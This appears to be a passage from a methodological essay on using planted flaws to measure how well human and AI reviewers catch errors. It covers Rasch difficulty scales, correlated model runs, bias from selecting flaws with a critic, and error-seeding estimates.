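Here θ is the reviewer's ability and b is the flaw's difficulty, on the same scale. A reviewer whose ability equals the flaw's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of catching it. The scale has no natural zero, so the experimenter has to choose one, such as the average reviewer's ability.

Suppose ten reviewers of ability 0 look for a flaw and three catch it. Setting P(catch) to 0.3 and rearranging gives:

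b = ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 0.85

The model then predicts that a better reviewer, with an ability of 1, would catch the flaw 54 per cent of the time. But ten reviewers give a very imprecise estimate. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent, which leaves a wide range of possible difficulties:

| | Catch rate at ability 0 | Difficulty, b | Predicted catch rate at ability 1 |
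|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest plausible | 65% | −0.63 | 84% |
| Best estimate | 30% | 0.85 | 54% |
| Hardest plausible | 7% | 2.64 | 16% |

With n reviewers and a catch rate of p, the standard error of b is roughly 1 ÷ √(n × p × (1 − p)), or 0.69 in this example. If 30 out of 100 reviewers caught the flaw, the interval for b would narrow to between 0.41 and 1.31.

Even a flaw that all ten reviewers miss could have a true catch rate of up to 31 per cent, or a difficulty as low as 0.81, so it may be no harder to catch than the flaw that three of them caught. Experimenters who keep only the flaws that a small pilot group missed may therefore keep some that are easier than they appear.

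The example assumes that the experimenter already knows the reviewers' abilities. Usually the experimenter has to estimate these and the flaws' difficulties together, which requires each reviewer to look for several flaws and several reviewers to look for each flaw.

The Rasch model also assumes that the difference between two reviewers is the same for every flaw, so all reviewers should find the same flaws hard. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) provides a rough test of this assumption. Alharbi put 145 errors into 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and had two open models review them, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. Newer models have long overtaken both. When the models saw only the text, Pixtral caught 67 per cent of the invalid statistical claims and Qwen caught 28 per cent, a difference of about 1.7 on the Rasch scale. For contradictory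 numbers, the catch rates were 36 and 1 per cent, a difference of about 4. These are averages over groups of errors, but no single pair of ability scores would fit both differences well.

Sonwane and colleagues found that the kind of bug that was harder for GPT-4o to repair was the easier one for Claude, which is another reason not to use one scale for all reviewers. It is safer to estimate difficulty separately for people and for each kind of model, and to check whether the flaws fall in a similar order of difficulty.

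More elaborate models relax some of these assumptions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes versions in which the catch rate can rise more steeply with ability for some items than for others, and versions that allow for lucky guesses and for slips by very able people. It also cites work that filters out unsolvable questions using each question's highest possible success rate. In a review test, a flaw that even the best reviewers usually miss is also worth rechecking to confirm that it is real. But each extra quantity takes more data to estimate, and ten reviewers are barely enough to estimate b.

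Another version, the *many-facet Rasch model*, can account for the strictness of each marker, the person who decides whether a review caught the flaw. A strict marker makes every flaw look harder to catch, and the model can correct for this if several markers score some of the same reviews.

No version alone shows whether reviewers overlooked a flaw or lacked the knowledge to recognise it. After the pilot, the experimenter should therefore still check whether the reviewers who missed the flaw can confirm it from the record.

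### Why ten runs are not ten reviewers

Running one language model ten times on a flaw is a reasonable way to measure how often that model catches it. The result is much weaker evidence of how difficult the flaw is for other reviewers, because every run has the same blind spots.

The *effective sample size* is the number of independent reviewers who would give an equally precise estimate. Suppose each of n runs has a probability p of catching the flaw, and the results of any two runs have a correlation of ρ. As *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives, the variance of the catch rate combines n variances of p(1 − p) with n(n − 1) covariances of ρp(1 − p), all divided by n²:

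variance = p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

For independent reviewers, the variance would be p(1 − p) divided by their number. The effective sample size is therefore:

n_eff = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

n_eff equals the number of runs when ρ is 0, and it equals 1 when ρ is 1, however many runs there are. For values of ρ in between, n_eff never exceeds 1 ÷ ρ.

Zhang and Martinez asked each of their models for ten judgements per item. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlations between a model's judgements of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgements were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.503, doubling the judgements to twenty would raise the effective number from 1.81 to 1.89, and no number of judgements could raise it above 1.99. If the ten runs in the Rasch example were equivalent to 1.81 independent reviewers, the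 standard error of b would rise from 0.69 to about 1.6.

These correlations are between items judged by the same model, so they apply most directly to an average catch rate over many flaws. For example, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) treats 72 runs on 24 flawed prediction models as a sample of 24, because the three runs on each prediction model always agreed. For the difficulty of a single flaw, the relevant correlation is between runs by the same reviewer, relative to runs by different reviewers. This correlation will also be high if each reviewer nearly always reaches the same verdict on the same flaw while different reviewers disagree.

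Using different models as judges helps, but less than using the same number of independent judges would. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts for a different task, reports a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. Adding a model from a new family is therefore better than adding another from the same family.

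Experimenters want to measure some of the correlation between reviewers, because a hard flaw should cause most of them to fail. But Kohli estimates that item difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about each item, explains only 6.8 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that expected of independent judges. The models seem to share many mistakes for other reasons, so if the real test will use human reviewers, the pilot should use them too.

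### Instructions and false alarms

A small change in instructions can make the same flaws look much easier to find. Alharbi's two models caught 12.1 per cent of the planted errors when given an ordinary request for a review, and 22.2 per cent when he added a sentence telling them to check the paper's claims against each other. On the Rasch scale, the errors became about 0.7 easier. The added instruction acted partly as a hint, because it emphasised comparing the abstract's numbers with the results, and figure descriptions with the images, which is where he had planted many of the errors.

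Alharbi doesn't report a false-alarm rate, so it is unclear whether the models also made more mistaken complaints. He counted an error as caught only if the review correctly identified where it was and what was wrong. This rule excludes vague criticism, but a review that makes many specific complaints could still find the error by luck.

In *FLAWS*, the measured difficulty of a flaw depended heavily on the number of complaints. Setting GPT-5's ability to 0 and treating its catch rates as those for a typical flaw gives a difficulty of 2.3 with one complaint (9.0 per cent caught) and 0.4 with ten (39.1 per cent), for the same reviewer and flaws.

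A subtlety score should therefore be reported with a false-alarm rate, as in "30 per cent of reviewers caught this flaw, while making an average of two false complaints about the clean copy". To compare flaws, the experimenter should use reviewers with similar false-alarm rates or limit every reviewer to the same number of complaints.

### Time to discovery

Recording how long reviewers take to name each flaw can help compare the subtlety of flaws that everyone eventually catches. If all the reviewers find one flaw within five minutes and another only after forty, the second is probably subtler, but it may just be near the end of the work. Experimenters can reduce the effect of position by varying the order in which reviewers read the sections, or by starting the clock when a reviewer reaches the relevant passage.

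Calculations of how long a flaw takes to find have to include the reviewers who never find it. Suppose ten reviewers have an hour each, and three of them find the flaw after 10, 25 and 50 minutes. The average for those three is 28 minutes, which makes the flaw look fairly easy to find, but the median for all ten is more than an hour.

### Comparing marks for clean and flawed copies

Marks are easy to collect, and researchers have used changes in them to test reviewers since at least 2024. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes an early experiment that compared the marks models gave papers before and after flaws such as exaggerated claims were added. Of the seven errors in Alexander's earthquake project, only the fabricated data lowered the average mark substantially, and even that drop is hard to interpret.

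For each error, the table compares the drop in marks with the maximum deduction under the rubric item that seems most relevant. Graders could also deduct points under other items.

| Planted error | Fall in average mark | Fall in GPT-6 Sol's mark | Value of the most relevant item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated data | 81 points | 92 points | Whole mark |
| Latitude adjustment missing from the model | 5 | 15 | 9.3 |
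| False headline result | 3 | 5 | 9.3 |
| Tests that check nothing | 3 | 4 | 3.7 |
| Wrong source named for the data | 2 | 2 | 9.3 |
| Causal claim for a model of association | 2 | 6 | 0.9 |
| Broken reference to a table | 0 | −1 (a rise) | 0.9 |

The large fall for fabricated data mostly reflects the severity the rubric assigns to it. Every grader also had to decide whether the paper used generated data and quote the evidence, so the result doesn't show how easily a reviewer would notice fabrication without being told to look for it.

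Low assigned severity can explain some of the small falls in marks. The broken reference was worth only 0.9 points, but repeated marks by the same grader differed by almost 4 points on average, so the marks could not reliably show that graders had caught the flaw, even if all of them had. GPT-6 Sol's mark fell by 4 points for the empty tests, which is about the full value of the item for tests, so it may have fully recognised the problem.

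Weak graders are another part of the explanation. Haiku 4.5 gave 100 per cent to all eight copies, so its marks contain no information about any of the errors. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave 100 per cent to the clean copy and to four of the flawed ones, including the one with the false headline result. That error is serious and the rubric left plenty of room to penalise it, so Gemini either missed it or badly misjudged its importance.

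The missing latitude adjustment is the flaw most likely to have been subtle for some graders and not for others. GPT-6 Sol's mark fell by 15 points and GPT-6 Luna's by 11, while GLM-5.3 Flash's fell by only 1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's did not change. Even here, a grader whose mark barely changed might have detected the mismatch and treated it as minor.

Alexander required a comment on every item that received less than full marks, so the comments could settle many of these questions. They would still omit errors that a grader noticed but did not penalise, unless the experimenter also asked graders to list every error they found. Planting each kind of error in several submissions would also help, because one broken reference in one paper can't show how subtle broken references usually are.

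## Adjusting flaws to a chosen level of subtlety

A flaw that every reviewer catches, or that none catches, gives no information about which reviewer is better. Before adjusting any flaws, the experimenter has to decide how hard they should be to catch, which depends on who will take the test.

### How hard the flaws should be

Suppose two reviewers have abilities of 0 and 1 on the Rasch scale. The table gives their predicted catch rates at five levels of difficulty. The last column gives how many flaws both would have to look for to have an 80 per cent chance of showing a difference at the 5 per cent significance level, if all the results are independent.

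| Difficulty of the flaws | Weaker reviewer | Stronger reviewer | Gap | Flaws needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy (−4) | 98% | 99% | 1 point | about 1,500 |
| Easy (−1) | 73% | 88% | 15 points | about 110 |
| Medium (0.5) | 38% | 62% | 24 points | about 60 |
| Hard (2) | 12% | 27% | 15 points | about 110 |
| Very hard (5) | 1% | 2% | 1 point | about 1,500 |

Medium flaws are the most efficient for this pair, but two much better reviewers, with abilities of 4 and 5, would catch 97 and 99 per cent of them. Experimenters rarely know the abilities in advance, so a set needs flaws of varied difficulty to cover the range of abilities they expect.

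On the astrophysics papers in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, the overall catch rates of twelve AI reviewers ranged from 1 to 71 per cent. The researchers planted errors at three levels of subtlety. Among numerical errors, a "subtle" one was a mismatch in the second decimal place between the abstract and the main text, a "clear" one was a pair of swapped digits, and a "blatant" one was a list of percentages that added up to more than 100. Two small models trained on past reviews caught under 5 per cent of even the blatant errors, while the three strongest systems caught 57 to 73 per cent of the subtle ones. The systems ranked in nearly the same order at every level.

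Such labels are only a rough guide to subtlety. The researchers call them levels of severity, and severity and subtlety change together from one level to the next. Among general errors, for example, the subtle ones include typos and the blatant ones include contradictions between the abstract and the rest of the paper. The researchers also warn that the levels don't match across types of error. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 80 per cent of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers but only 18 per cent of the citation errors, although both types had the same mixture of levels.

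Planted flaws of varied difficulty are well suited to comparing reviewers, but they are the wrong basis for estimating how many natural errors a reviewer will miss in practice, because the catch rate depends largely on how difficult the experimenter chose to make the flaws.

### Changing the flaw or changing the task

Some controls change the flaw itself, and others change the conditions in which reviewers look for it. The table shows six controls, with examples from the bill-splitting program.

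| Control | Acts on | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the effect | Flaw | The shares add up to a pound too much | They add up to a penny too much |
| Places to compare | Flaw | One line contradicts the function's description | Two functions look right alone, but one returns pounds and the other expects pence |
| Distance from cause to symptom | Flaw | The bill is wrong straight away | The next party's bill is wrong |
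| Knowledge required | Flaw | Ordinary arithmetic | Knowing that Python rounds 2.5 down to 2 |
| Surrounding material | Task | The function alone | The whole program |
| Time and tools | Task | An hour, with permission to run the program | Five minutes of reading |

The size of a flaw's effect changes how subtle the flaw is only for a reviewer who can observe that effect. Someone running the program will notice a missing pound sooner than a missing penny, but someone reading the code sees the same wrong symbol in both cases.

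Spreading an error over several places can make it harder or easier to find. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) separates "surface" errors, such as a flipped sign that a reader can catch within one equation, from errors in claims, logic or experimental design that require context from a paragraph or the whole paper. An error is probably harder to find when the reviewer has to combine two distant passages. But if a wrong sample size contradicts the right one in three places, the reviewer has three chances to notice. Changing every mention to the same wrong number would make that error subtler.

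Deleting text is another way to make a flaw subtler. Litvak found his first set of errors too basic because the language models caught them immediately. Over several rounds of revision, he began removing passages, including a statistical transformation that one paper's analysis required and a sentence explaining how another paper's main measure was calculated. Seven of the final 100 errors got past every system, and all seven were omissions. In one, he had removed a paper's statements about preregistering the study and reporting every measure. A careful reviewer might ask about this, but one who doesn't may think other problems matter more. An experimenter who plants omissions therefore needs to be especially careful to check that each one is a flaw.

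How much harder a flaw is to catch when it requires more knowledge depends on the reviewer's tools. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* planted 45 citation errors in machine learning and 45 in astrophysics. General knowledge of the field was enough to detect 14 of the machine-learning errors, such as a well-known method credited to the wrong paper, but only 4 of the astrophysics errors. GPT-5.5 caught 58 per cent of the machine-learning errors and 18 per cent of the astrophysics errors. Skepthical, a system the same researchers built, has to retrieve and read the cited papers, and it caught 53 and 47 per cent respectively. Different models planted the errors in the two fields, which may explain some of the gap between GPT-5.5's two results.

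Reviewers may not use the tools they have. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and fetch papers, either a one-sentence request for a review or long, detailed instructions. On the astrophysics papers, changing only the instructions raised its catch rate from 29 to 61 per cent. It wrote no scripts to check the papers' calculations when given the short request, but wrote 21 when given the detailed instructions. It fetched no cited papers in either case. An experimenter should therefore record which tools reviewers used as well as which ones they had.

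The amount of material can also make a flaw impossible to find. One external system reads only the first 15 pages of a paper, but some test papers could be up to 20 pages long. An error on page 17 would count against that system however obvious it was.

It is best to first choose a task that matches the work the experimenter wants to learn about, and then adjust only the flaws. For example, McAleese and colleagues let their human reviewers run code and consult manuals. Taking those tools away would have made every bug harder to catch, but the results would then have applied to a different job.

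### Effect size in an audit of clinical models

Statistical models allow unusually exact control over the size of a flaw. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries alone*, trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial to predict either death or the combined outcome of death or dependency. They made three flawed copies of each, giving 24 flaws. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then audited every model three times. It could request predictions for any patients it invented but could not see inside the models.

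The planted flaws acted on the *log-odds* of a bad outcome, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the predicted risk. If f(x) is the original prediction for a patient x, the flawed model returns f(x) + δ(x). Liu and Yang used three versions of δ:

- For a subgroup, such as women with a particular visual deficit, δ is −1. This would lower a predicted risk of 50 per cent to 27 per cent.
- For an implausible step, δ is +1 or −1 for every patient above some age, blood pressure or delay before entering the trial.
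- For a reversed risk factor, δ is −2(f(x) − f(x₀)), where x₀ is the same patient with the factor set to a reference value. If the factor originally raised the log-odds by 0.5, it now lowers them by 0.5.

The researchers chose the size of the first two kinds directly. The size of a reversal depends on the factor's original strength, so reversing a factor that has no effect changes nothing. After one randomly chosen factor turned out to have almost no effect, they replaced it and required an average effect of at least 0.25.

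GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits. All three failures were on one model, in which the effect of a visuospatial disorder had been reversed. That factor's average effect was 0.29, the smallest of any reversed factor, and the others ranged from 0.44 to 1.75. Repeated audits of the same model always agreed, so the results amount to 23 successes in 24 attempts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 80 to 99 per cent for the success rate.

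This fits the idea that smaller effects are harder to find, but one missed flaw can't establish a threshold. The comparison also depends on how one measures size. Among patients whose predictions changed, the missed reversal moved the log-odds by an average of 0.58. A reversal of atrial fibrillation in another model moved them by 0.63, and GPT-6 Astra found it every time. The two flaws were in different kinds of model, so something other than size may explain the different results.

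The set was too easy for comparing good auditors. A script written to look for these three kinds of flaw found all 24, and GPT-6 Astra found 23. An experimenter could make the steps harder to find by reducing them from 1.0 to 0.5 or 0.3, but only up to a point, because the unaltered models also contain small steps. In both clean and flawed models, GPT-6 Astra reported many problems that failed the researchers' check. Most of these were real features of the models, but smaller than the check's threshold of 0.25. A planted step that small might be no worse than the irregularities around it, and then a reviewer would have no reason to single it out.

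### What selection by a critic does

Instead of changing a flaw, an experimenter can plant many and keep the ones that a critic misses. OpenAI's rule for CriticGPT was that a critic had to miss the bug at least once in three attempts. If the critic catches a bug with probability p, and the attempts are independent, it catches the bug all three times with probability p³. The bug therefore passes with probability 1 − p³:

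| Critic's true catch rate, p | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 27% |
| 0.8 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 88% |
| 0.2 | 99% |

The rule removes most of the easy bugs but still lets through about a quarter of those that the critic catches nine times out of ten. Suppose that half the bugs in a pool have a catch rate of 0.9 and half have a catch rate of 0.5, for an average of 0.70. After selection, the average is:

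(0.9 × 0.271 + 0.5 × 0.875) ÷ (0.271 + 0.875) ≈ 0.59

A stricter rule that keeps only bugs the critic misses all three times would lower the average to 0.50, because almost all the bugs kept would come from the harder half. But it would keep only 6 per cent of the pool, compared with 57 per cent under the looser rule, so the planter would have to write about nine times as many bugs to end up with the same number.

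### Difficulty that shrinks on retest

Selected flaws look harder during selection than they are, because some of them passed by luck. In the example, the critic catches an average of 48 per cent of the surviving bugs over the three attempts used for selection. If the same critic tries the same bugs again, it will catch 59 per cent. Under the stricter rule, the figure rises from 0 to 50 per cent.

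Research on adversarially collected questions shows a related effect. For *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) paid people to write questions about short passages and kept only those that a language model answered wrongly. They did this separately with three models, each of which scored zero by exact match on the questions written against it. They then retrained each model on the same data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. The retrained models answered 11 to 20 per cent of the validation questions correctly, so part of the original difficulty had come from chance details of the original training runs.

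Questions that beat a stronger model were also somewhat harder for people, who scored about 63 per cent on questions written against the weakest model and between 58 and 59 per cent on those written against the strongest. However, the share of questions that none of three other people could answer as the writer intended rose from 12 to 17 per cent, and Bartolo and colleagues discarded those questions. Writers also succeeded less often against the stronger models, so harder questions took more attempts to collect.

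### Unfair comparisons

Using one critic to select flaws can reverse a comparison between reviewers or make equally good reviewers appear to differ. Suppose the critic catches logic bugs 90 per cent of the time and data bugs 50 per cent of the time, while another reviewer has these rates reversed. On a pool with equal numbers of each, both average 70 per cent. If the experimenter keeps only the bugs that the critic misses at least once in three attempts, most of the remaining bugs are data bugs. On these remaining bugs, the critic averages 59 per cent and the other reviewer 81 per cent.

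*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured this kind of bias with 18 language models and four sets of questions about language and everyday reasoning. The researchers used one model at a time to filter out easy questions, then tested all 18 on the rest. Filtering with a stronger model generally left questions that were harder for all the models. But nearly every model fell in the ranking when it was the filter, and none rose.

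The rankings also became less stable. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80 to 90 per cent before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, they mostly scored between 35 and 45 per cent, close to guessing, so a few lucky answers could change the order. On the two sets with records of individual human answers, the questions left after filtering were also the ones people disagreed about most. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these questions were difficult, ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Selecting planted flaws carries a similar risk, since invalid ones are easy to miss.

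These experiments used exam-style questions and models that are now very old, so the effects may be quite different in size for planted flaws. The shrinkage on retest should still happen, because it follows from selecting on noisy results. The bias against the critic should happen whenever reviewers have different blind spots.

The main remedy is to measure difficulty with reviewers that were not used to select the flaws. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not measuring the difficulty of questions with the model that filtered them. An experimenter can use one critic while collecting planted flaws and hold back others, ideally from different developers, to measure how hard the flaws are to find.

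Using several critics to select flaws makes the selection less dependent on one critic's weaknesses. Ebadian and colleagues did this for their pairs of experiment designs, removing pairs that a group of models judged correctly in both orders. They note that this makes the set harder but does not check its validity. Models in the group may still be at a disadvantage if they also appear in the final comparison.

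Experimenters can also encourage difficult flaws without requiring them. *Models in the Loop* (2021) describes paying question writers a bonus for beating a model while still accepting their other questions. This keeps questions that the model answers correctly by luck, as well as easier ones for comparing weaker reviewers. Writers may still focus on the model's particular weaknesses, so experimenters need to measure difficulty separately here too.

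### From draft to frozen set

Once the task is settled, the planter should draft more flaws than the test needs, varying one control at a time. If the flaw is a step planted in a prediction model, for example, some drafts could use a step of 1.0 and others a step of 0.4. Every draft has to pass the validity checks before the pilot, and small changes need particular attention. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* examined 40 of its planted errors and judged 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not errors. The doubtful ones were mostly changed numbers and altered claims about results.

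A pilot is necessary even if the planter is confident about the difficulty. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect Result in AI Code Review* (2026) reports a test of a system that judges whether claims about buggy code are true. The researchers made true claims false with small changes, such as moving a fault to a different place or altering a quantity. They predicted that the system would recognise 40 to 75 per cent of the false claims, but it recognised all 12. If its true success rate were 75 per cent, that would happen only about 3 per cent of the time. Six of the claims were recognisable from their form alone, so they were easy for a reason unrelated to the intended difficulty.

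The pilot reviewers should resemble the final ones but not be the same people or models. Their catch rates can guide the adjustment. Suppose they catch 95 per cent of the steps of size 1.0 and 20 per cent of those of size 0.4. If the log-odds of a catch rise linearly with size, they should catch half of the steps of about 0.6. This linearity is assumed, so the experimenter has to test some steps of that size as well.

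Reaching the target may take several rounds, as it did for Litvak. Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias in Large Language Models*, used a similar cycle to control the number of language errors in a text. Their program could alter only certain words, so they adjusted the share of those words it changed until the average error rate was within one percentage point of the target. A program can count errors with almost no effort, but each new estimate of a catch rate needs more reviews, so an experimenter adjusting subtlety should accept a much wider margin.

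If every pilot reviewer misses a flaw, the experimenter should check that it is real before making it easier to find. If every reviewer catches it, their comments can show whether they noticed the error itself or a sign that it was planted. Any flaw the planter changes should be treated as a new one, with its own record and validity checks.

After the last adjustment, a fresh group of reviewers should measure the whole set. The experimenter should report these results instead of the pilot's, which are biased because they were used to choose the flaws. Removing more flaws because of the new results would bring back that bias and require another measurement. If the new results show enough spread, the experimenter can freeze the altered work, records, instructions and scoring rules. Liu and Yang froze their list of flaws and judging rules before the first audit, so they could not adjust either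 to suit the results.

A frozen set still becomes easier as reviewers improve. In Bartolo and colleagues' study, the strongest model scored 58 per cent on questions that the weakest could never answer. Publishing the flaws can also make them useless, because later models may train on the answers. Litvak published his set anyway, reasoning that it would be easy to repeat the exercise with ten new papers.

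Flaws need replacing when the best reviewers catch nearly all of them or when the answers may have leaked. The experimenter should keep some old flaws alongside the new ones and have at least one earlier reviewer look for both. Otherwise, a fall in the average catch rate could mean either harder flaws or worse reviewers. The earlier reviewer also has to stay the same, which is difficult with commercial models. Litvak points out that providers update the systems behind some model names without changing the names, and they eventually withdraw old versions. A model that the experimenter can download and store is a safer choice for the repeat reviewer, provided it can catch some of the new flaws.

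## Errors that the planter cannot conceive

Adjusting a set of flaws changes how hard they are to catch, but in most sets every flaw is still one that somebody thought of. Natural errors have no such limit, which leads to an argument against relying on planted flaws:

1. To plant a flaw on purpose and record why it is wrong, a planter has to know that it is wrong.
2. The work that reviewers will check in practice may contain errors that the planter would not recognise as errors.
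3. A reviewer with similar knowledge or training may not recognise them either.
4. The reviewer could therefore catch nearly all the planted flaws and still miss most of these natural errors.

The argument shows that a high catch rate can be misleading. Whether a particular rate is misleading depends on how common the unrecognised errors are and how often reviewers miss them, and the planted flaws provide no information about either. The argument's first step also applies only to deliberate planting. A fixed rule that swaps "and" for "or" can produce an error that the rule's author never imagined, though only in the form that the rule allows.

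### Why an error goes unplanted

Suppose the bill-splitting program also divides tips, and has its own code for rounding half a penny up. Python's built-in `round` turns 2.5 into 2. A planter who believes it gives 3 cannot conceive that replacing the program's rounding code with `round` would introduce an error, and might even use that edit as a harmless control.

A planter may also know about an error but be unable to produce it. For example, they may try to write a bug that appears only when two customers pay at the same moment, and end up with code that works. Or they may understand an error but never think of planting it. A planter who knows that the yen has no smaller unit may alter only loops and never consider planting a currency bug.

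The experimenter can find out why a planter hasn't produced a certain error by describing the error and asking for it. If the planter then produces it, a longer list of suggestions would have been enough. If the planter understands the request but fails, the experimenter needs a more skilled planter. If the planter insists that the altered code is correct when evidence shows that it isn't, the error has to come from another source.

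The best models rarely have trouble acting out a mistake described to them. Yeltekin (2026), in *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, gave 13 models 60 questions about short Python programs, covering 30 known misconceptions. One is that Python always evaluates both sides of an "and". If a program checks that a list isn't empty "and" then looks at its first item, a student who believes this would expect it to crash when the list is empty. The models had to choose the answer that a student with the stated misconception would give. Anthropic's Opus 5 did so 96.7 per cent of the time, but Qwen3-coder, a smaller model specialised for programming, managed only 45.0 per cent and usually gave the correct answer instead.

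Yeltekin attributes such failures to training on correct code. The general-purpose Qwen3 model of the same size supports this, scoring 86.7 per cent. But among the smallest Qwen2.5 models, the coding version outscored the general one, 53.4 to 38.3 per cent, so the effect is not consistent. The models were also given both the misconception and a list of possible answers, so the experiment tests only whether they can carry out a mistake.

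Keeping up a mistaken belief is harder than choosing one wrong answer. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) tested seven open models that played students with an assigned misconception. The models gave up their wrong answers about equally often whether the feedback addressed that misconception, addressed a different one or only pointed out that the answer was wrong. A person with a real misunderstanding would repeat the mistake in every part of the work that depends on it, but a planter with this weakness may produce only an isolated slip.

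### What a missing kind of error costs

One of the oldest uses of planted errors is to estimate how many natural ones are left in a program. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report from the Polytechnic Institute of New York, credits the idea to internal memoranda by H. D. Mills. It comes from wildlife surveys. To count the fish in a lake, biologists can release some marked fish, catch a sample and see what share of the sample is marked. For errors, the calculation is:

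estimated natural errors = natural errors found × (errors planted ÷ planted errors found)

Suppose that an experimenter plants 50 errors, and reviewers find 40 of them along with 20 natural errors. The estimate is 20 × 50 ÷ 40 = 25 natural errors in all, so five should remain. This assumes that reviewers catch natural errors as often as planted ones, which is 80 per cent of the time. If they don't, the same 20 discoveries mean something quite different:

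| True catch rate for natural errors | Natural errors in all | Natural errors remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25 | 5 |
| 60% | 33 | 13 |
| 40% | 50 | 30 |
| 20% | 100 | 80 |

At a true rate of 40 per cent, the estimate of total errors is too low by a factor of two, but the estimate of remaining errors is too low by a factor of six. Whether a program is safe to release usually depends on the number of errors remaining.

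An unplanted kind of error can produce this result. Suppose 25 of the 50 natural errors resemble the planted ones, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of those, or 20. The other 25 are of kinds that neither the planter nor the reviewers recognise, so nobody finds them. The estimate of 25 is then correct for the errors that resemble the planted ones but omits the other 25.

The usual statistical precautions would not reveal the problem. If 40 of 50 planted errors are caught, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the catch rate is about 67 to 89 per cent, which gives an estimated total of 23 to 30 natural errors. Planting 500 errors of the same kinds would narrow that range but would not bring it closer to the true total of 50.

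The 1977 report also describes a method that needs no planter. Two people look for errors independently, and the overlap between their lists takes the place of the planted errors. In the example, each person might find 20 of the 25 recognisable errors, and 16 of those might be on both lists. The estimate is 20 × 20 ÷ 16, or 25 again. According to the report, if some errors are inherently harder to find, the method underestimates the total because it effectively counts only the easier ones. If the two people miss different errors because they search in different ways, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high.

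The report also proposes sorting errors by difficulty and making a separate estimate for each category. This helps only with errors that somebody can categorize, so a kind of error that never turns up isn't reflected in any of the estimates.

*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* later tested some of these assumptions on 17 Pascal programs that different people had written to do the same job. The researchers made 408 altered copies, each with one planted error, and measured how long each took to fail. Both planted and natural errors ranged from easy to extremely hard to find, which the researchers took as support for the view that the two are about equally difficult. This support is weak, because two sets can cover the same range and have very different averages. The researchers also found that a planted error occasionally corrected a natural one.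 *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, calls the assumptions behind such estimates "troubling" but still prefers an estimate with known weaknesses to a guess.

### What CriticGPT learned from planted bugs

A reviewer trained on planted flaws can learn to leave out the types of error that the planters rarely include, as CriticGPT did after training on bugs that contractors planted. McAleese and colleagues found that on natural bugs, the version of CriticGPT without the additional search step could be less thorough than ChatGPT.

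The researchers give two other possible reasons for this. The new critic was more cautious, making fewer claims but getting a larger share of them right, and it had received less training than ChatGPT. Compared with a version of ChatGPT that had a similar amount of training, the critic was more thorough and more accurate on natural bugs. Practice on planted bugs had therefore helped with natural ones, but less than the results on planted bugs suggested.

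The omitted types did appear among the planted bugs, but rarely. The contractors could evidently think of them but seldom chose them, so an experimenter could have dealt with the problem by asking for more. Adding the search step, which makes the critic comment on more passages and keeps the reviews that score best, generally improved results on both planted and natural bugs, so some of the missing types may have been errors that the critic could still recognise but had stopped mentioning.

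McAleese and colleagues' experiment with programming contests comes closer to testing errors that nobody conceived, because the bugs were ChatGPT's own. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose the correct solution from each pair and could not run the code. An early critic did not significantly help them.

The result fits the argument, but it has other possible explanations. The researchers used a great deal of computing to find the solutions but made only one attempt to review each, and they suspect that this imbalance caused the result. The critic also lacked the final version's search step and training. Finally, the researchers were looking for pairs that people found difficult, so the bugs may have been hard for ordinary reasons rather than because a planter could not have imagined them.

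### When the planter covers almost every error

In one unusual case, researchers were able to measure what share of natural errors a planter could produce. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) tried to teach small models to correct their own mistakes. The researchers examined the mistakes models made when multiplying four-digit numbers, then wrote a program that planted six similar kinds of error, such as a wrong carry or a changed digit.

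To measure coverage, they collected 100 solutions with natural mistakes from each of three models. For each mistake, they had the program plant 10,000 errors at the same step and checked whether any matched the model's wrong result exactly. Between 95.3 and 99.0 per cent of the natural mistakes had a match.

Allowing 10,000 attempts makes this a generous test, because an error that the program produces on average only once in 10,000 attempts would still have a 63 per cent chance of counting as covered. But for 70 per cent of the mistakes by a model called Qwen2.5, the program had more than a 15 per cent chance of producing the same wrong result in a single attempt.

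This measurement is possible because every step in a multiplication has one right answer that a computer can check. The researchers can collect as many natural mistakes as they like without overlooking any wrong calculations, and they can tell whether a planted mistake matches a natural one by comparing the two numbers. In a research paper, the same misunderstanding can take many forms, so somebody has to judge whether two errors match. More importantly, the comparison can include only natural errors that somebody has noticed.

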